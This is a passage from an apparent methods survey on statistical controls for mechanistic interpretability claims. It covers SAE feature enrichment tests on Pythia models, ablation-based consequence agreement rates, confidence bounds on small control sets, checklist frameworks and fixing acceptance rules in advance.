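Testing the gap over matched controls can show that an advantage is real even when most of the effect has nothing to do with the explanation. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, the real direction's effect reliably exceeded the shuffled control's in two of three repetitions, although the control reproduced most of it. Eftekharizadeh therefore set a limit on the ratio

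R = |effect of the control| / |effect of the real direction|

and required the upper end of its 95% interval to be below 0.50. This ratio becomes unstable when the real effect is close to zero. On Qwen3-1.7B it ranged from 23 to 124 for one intervention, because the real effect was only 0.00004. The rule therefore also requires the real effect to differ reliably from zero. As a further check, the control's own effect must be small compared with that of actually changing the cue.

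A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met all these requirements when the edit replaced the cue information instead of erasing it. But the real direction's edits were about 3 times as large as the shuffled control's and 12 times as large as the random control's, which could explain the advantage. Eftekharizadeh left the rule unchanged and reported both the pass and the difference in edit size.

Combining criteria helps when each rules out a different mistake. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, checks whether a circuit contains the components that human researchers found, whether ablating it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. A circuit that scores well only because it is large would fail the last check.

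### The SAE enrichment experiment

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applied an independent test of consequences to SAE features. The researchers trained four SAEs, one for each of two layers in Pythia-160M and two layers in Pythia-410M. They used 60% of the text for training, 20% for labelling the features and the remaining 20% for the independent test.

They labelled each feature with the token whose frequency rises most when the feature is active:

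enrichment = token's share of the tokens that follow when the feature is active / token's share of all tokens

If "York" makes up 0.1% of all tokens but 5% of those that follow when a feature is active, its enrichment is the ratio of the two, 50. The test accepts a label if the token's enrichment is above 4 and the token occurs at least 60 times. The minimum count is there because a few coincidences can give a rare token a huge ratio.

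Each SAE had four negative controls:

- a random direction
- the direction of its most enriched feature, with the coordinates shuffled
- the same direction with noise added
- the least active feature that was active at all

The test accepted none of these 16 controls, and none scored above 1.2, although the features used to make the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. In an earlier version of the experiment, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed.

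The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and asked whether they help the model predict the tokens in their labels. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the activation and calculated

S = (rise in loss on the labelled token − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

Ablation supports a label if S is above 1.96 and the loss on the token rises. For example, if the loss rises by 0.30 on "York" and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, S is 2.8 and ablation supports the label. The matched controls were other features from the same SAE that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels. The researchers tested them on the original feature's token.

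The share of accepted candidates that pass such a test is the consequence agreement rate (CAR):

CAR = accepted candidates that the independent test supports / accepted candidates tested

Of the 600 selected features, 191 had labels that were too rare in the last part of the text to test. Of these, 118 were labelled with the "send" in "Townsend", a name that appeared in only one article of the labelling text. Another 4 features had no suitable match. Ablation supported 183 of the remaining 405, a CAR of 0.45, compared with 0.005 for the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.29 to 0.58.

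Enrichment is therefore informative, but fewer than half of the tested labels had causal support, even though the test rejected every negative control. The researchers matched three controls to each feature and combined their results by majority vote. With only one control per feature, the control rate was 0.02. Counting the untestable features as unsupported would lower the CAR from 0.45 to 0.31.

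### Which configurations the positive controls validated

The unsupported labels could be wrong, or the ablation test could have missed real effects. To find out which, the researchers used positive controls that should strongly affect the labelled token. For each feature, they ablated the direction that most increases the token's score (the score's gradient). This should damage predictions of that token more than other predictions.

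| SAE | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The researchers relied on the positive controls only where fewer than 10% had the opposite effect, which left the two Pythia-160M configurations. In these, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. If it also detected 90% of real feature effects, the true share of enriched features with an effect would be 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%. The share could be higher, because the positive controls were chosen for their strength and the test may miss more of the weaker effects of real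 features.

In the Pythia-410M configurations, ablating the gradient often did not have the intended effect, so the positive controls cannot show how sensitive the test is. The test may still work there, since in layer 8 it supported 42% of the enriched features while detecting only 7% of the positive controls.

The CAR also depends on which consequence researchers test. When they activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% of the 405 labels had support. Counting support from either intervention raised this to 70%. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of the increase may come from a more permissive test.

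### Confidence bounds on small control sets

If a test's true null acceptance rate is p, the chance that it rejects n independent controls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Controls accepted | Highest compatible null acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 17% |
| 0 of 72 | 4% |
| 0 of 299 | 1% |

The enrichment test has a null acceptance rate of 17%, so its ratio of positive to null acceptance would be only about 6 even if it accepted every correct label. The 4% limit applies to the closure experiment's combined tests, which rejected 72 empty reductions.

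These limits assume independent controls. The 16 controls in the enrichment experiment were four constructions, each repeated on four SAEs. If every repetition of a construction gave the same result, there would be only four independent results, and the limit would rise to 53%. The limits also apply only to the kinds of control tested. Testing more random directions would tighten the limit for random directions but would not show how often the test accepts a convincing near-copy of a real feature.

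Kamitani and Shirakawa advise against inferring a test's null acceptance rate from its design. In their example, the task is to identify one image among 100, so the expected chance rate is 1%. Negative controls might instead succeed 5% of the time, perhaps because the wrong images are easy to rule out, which would make the test only as strong as a choice among 20.

### A shuffled control that beat the real direction

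Eftekharizadeh's first trials on Qwen3-1.7B tested whether the model uses an expert's suggested answer, the cue, when it explains its own choice. A shuffled control did better than the direction under test. The model clearly represented the cue, since a direction fitted to the activations predicted 91% of the variation between prompts with different cues.

Eftekharizadeh then erased this direction and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved towards those it would make with another cue. On this scale, 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. The results for 35 questions were:

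| Direction erased | Necessity effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real cue direction | −0.0019 | −0.0089 to +0.0045 |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | −0.0094 | −0.0155 to −0.0033 |

The shuffled direction had about five times the effect of the real one, but both effects were tiny and had the opposite sign from the one expected. A researcher who tested only whether each effect differed reliably from zero would have accepted the shuffled direction and rejected the real one.

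On a second set of 58 questions, the shuffled control had almost no effect, but a random direction with the same covariance as the activations had an effect of +0.0063. The real direction's effect was −0.0030, and its interval again included zero. Since a different control had the larger effect this time, a flaw in one control probably doesn't explain both results. Neither trial established that the model uses the cue.

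### A rule that rejected the correct answer

Uyar, in *What Survives Control Calibration?*, tested a rule that was too strict. Each candidate was an algorithm that a network might implement, together with a map from the algorithm's variables to the network. Its score was the number of bits needed to describe the explanation and its errors on new data, so lower was better. To pass, a candidate had to:

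- score within 0.01 bits per example of the best candidate
- have reliably smaller errors than matched controls on test data
- keep this advantage on a different kind of data without refitting

The error threshold was the 5th percentile of errors among controls of similar complexity. The controls used random locations in the network, shuffled pairs of inputs or an untrained model.

Uyar applied the rule to three systems, considering 120 combinations of settings for each: an artificial system with a planted algorithm, a small transformer, and GPT-2 Small. No candidate passed, not even the planted algorithm, because its errors matched the control threshold on both kinds of data and the rule required an improvement over that threshold.

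The rule also had a flaw that made it impossible to pass in these experiments. In all three systems, the best candidate was ineligible because there were too few controls of similar complexity. No other candidate scored within 0.01 bits of it, so every eligible candidate failed the first condition. In the two transformers, the eligible candidates with the best scores also did worse than the controls, so they would have failed even if that condition had been relaxed.

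Because the planted algorithm failed, a rejection under this rule is weak evidence against a candidate. Uyar recommends testing planted answers directly and reporting ineligible candidates separately from those that lose to controls. Researchers should also report candidates they could not evaluate, such as 28 of the 120 combinations for GPT-2 Small.

### What to do after a failed control

A failed control leaves four reasonable options, and the right one depends on why the control scored high.

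**Dropping the metric** is the best choice when its score does not depend on the property being tested. For example, CKA gives the same score whichever mapping between two models is proposed.

When a metric captures something generic as well as something real, researchers should interpret only its excess over the control. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Report a Baseline* calls for the observed score, the averages for 100 random vectors and three untrained models, and the differences. If the score is 0.48 and the two averages are 0.30 and 0.35, the excess over the stronger control is 0.13. This excess needs its own confidence interval because both scores are uncertain. Subtraction also assumes that the score is the sum of its generic and specific parts, which may not be true in a network with backup components.

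When a high score doesn't support the original claim, it may still support a weaker one. The enrichment results support "this feature tends to be active before 'York'" better than "the model uses this feature to predict 'York'". For such cases, Mechanistic Validity suggests describing a circuit that is sufficient but not necessary as "a capable route, not shown necessary", and one that is both sufficient and necessary but also matters for other tasks as a "real mechanism, not task-specific".

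Repairing the control is justified if it was not really empty or differed from the candidate in some irrelevant way. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the model's answer into its later explanation, which shifted the explanation about 19% as much as changing the cue did. Activations from a prompt with a different cue had almost the same effect, because the procedure had put activations from the cue sentence in the wrong positions. After Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue in the comparison prompt with a neutral sentence of the same length, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022.

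Repairing a control is risky because a researcher can keep changing it until the preferred explanation outscores it. Researchers should therefore repair a control only for a problem they can check without looking at the candidate explanation's score, such as misaligned positions. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rechecking that each control has its defining property whenever the setting changes. Researchers should also keep the original result in the report and test the repaired control on new data.

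### Fixed checklists and controls chosen for each claim

Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria* lists 27 conditions, from stating a result that would disprove the claim to testing it in another family of models. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five levels, from "proposed" to "validated". A claim has to meet every condition for a level, so strong evidence of one kind cannot make up for missing evidence of another.

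A fixed list of criteria makes omissions easy to see. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M3 — Baseline Separation* requires a score at least 0.10 above those of both random vectors and an untrained model. The framework calls this the most commonly violated measurement criterion. It also reports finding no published circuit paper that gives a formal ratio between a circuit's necessity for its own task and its necessity for a related one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) presents a tool that checks written explanations against a shorter list. In a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit, the tool flagged a lack of evidence that the result held for other starting points or tie-breaking rules during pruning.

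A study can meet a checklist's requirement for null baselines with controls that are easy to reject, as the enrichment experiment's 16 controls were. Fixed thresholds can also be too lenient. Mechanistic Validity accepts a circuit as specific if its necessity ratio is above 1, so a circuit whose removal lowers performance by 30% on its own task and 29% on a related one would pass (the framework calls this "weak specificity"). A long checklist can be too strict as well. A correct explanation with a 95% chance of meeting each of 27 independent conditions would meet them all only 25% of the time.

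Lamsiyah and colleagues match the evidence they require to the claim being made. Suppose a researcher replaces the words in a sentence but keeps its grammar. A feature that represents the grammatical construction should stay active, but one that represents a particular word need not. Checking whether the feature stays active is therefore a suitable test only for the claim about grammar. For a claim that SAE features help with prediction, they recommend a comparison with probes trained on the original activations with the same information. Strong evidence for a mechanism requires controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways.

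This approach produces more relevant controls, but it sets no numerical limits and leaves more to the researcher's judgement. A researcher could choose a plausible control that is easy to beat, such as the random direction in Eftekharizadeh's experiment on Llama-3.2-3B. Only the shuffled labels exposed the problem in that experiment, and Mechanistic Validity's random vectors and untrained models would not test for it.

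The two approaches work best together. A fixed list can require a negative control, a positive control and a stated ablation method for every causal claim. Researchers should then choose specific controls to suit the claim and explain what those controls do and don't match.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Researchers can make any acceptance rule meaningless by choosing its threshold after seeing the scores. Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 questions into separate sets for developing the method, settling the remaining choices and running the final test. The software allowed only one final analysis with each of three random seeds. On Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of +0.0018 in the second set, with an interval that excluded zero. In the final test the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero, so stopping after the second set would have produced a false success.

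*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* set thresholds in advance for a study of small recurrent networks and rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. A plan for a negative result should include the smallest effect the test could detect. Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating it in the conclusion, by writing "no link detectable above 0.10" instead of "no link".

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. Those who ran the enrichment experiment had committed to withdrawing their claim if the interval for the difference included zero. Their first run with matched controls supported 0.46 of features and 0.07 of controls. They then changed how they divided the text, labelled features, performed ablations and matched controls, and got the published rates of 0.45 and 0.005. The second analysis is better designed, but they designed it after seeing the first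 result. Because they reported both results, readers can see that the changes barely affected the rate for real features but lowered the rate for controls.

Finalizing a rule too early can also preserve a mistake, as Uyar's experiment shows. Researchers should first try the rule on positive and negative controls and correct it if it rejects known correct answers or accepts empty ones. They can then finalize it and apply it to data they did not use to make those corrections.
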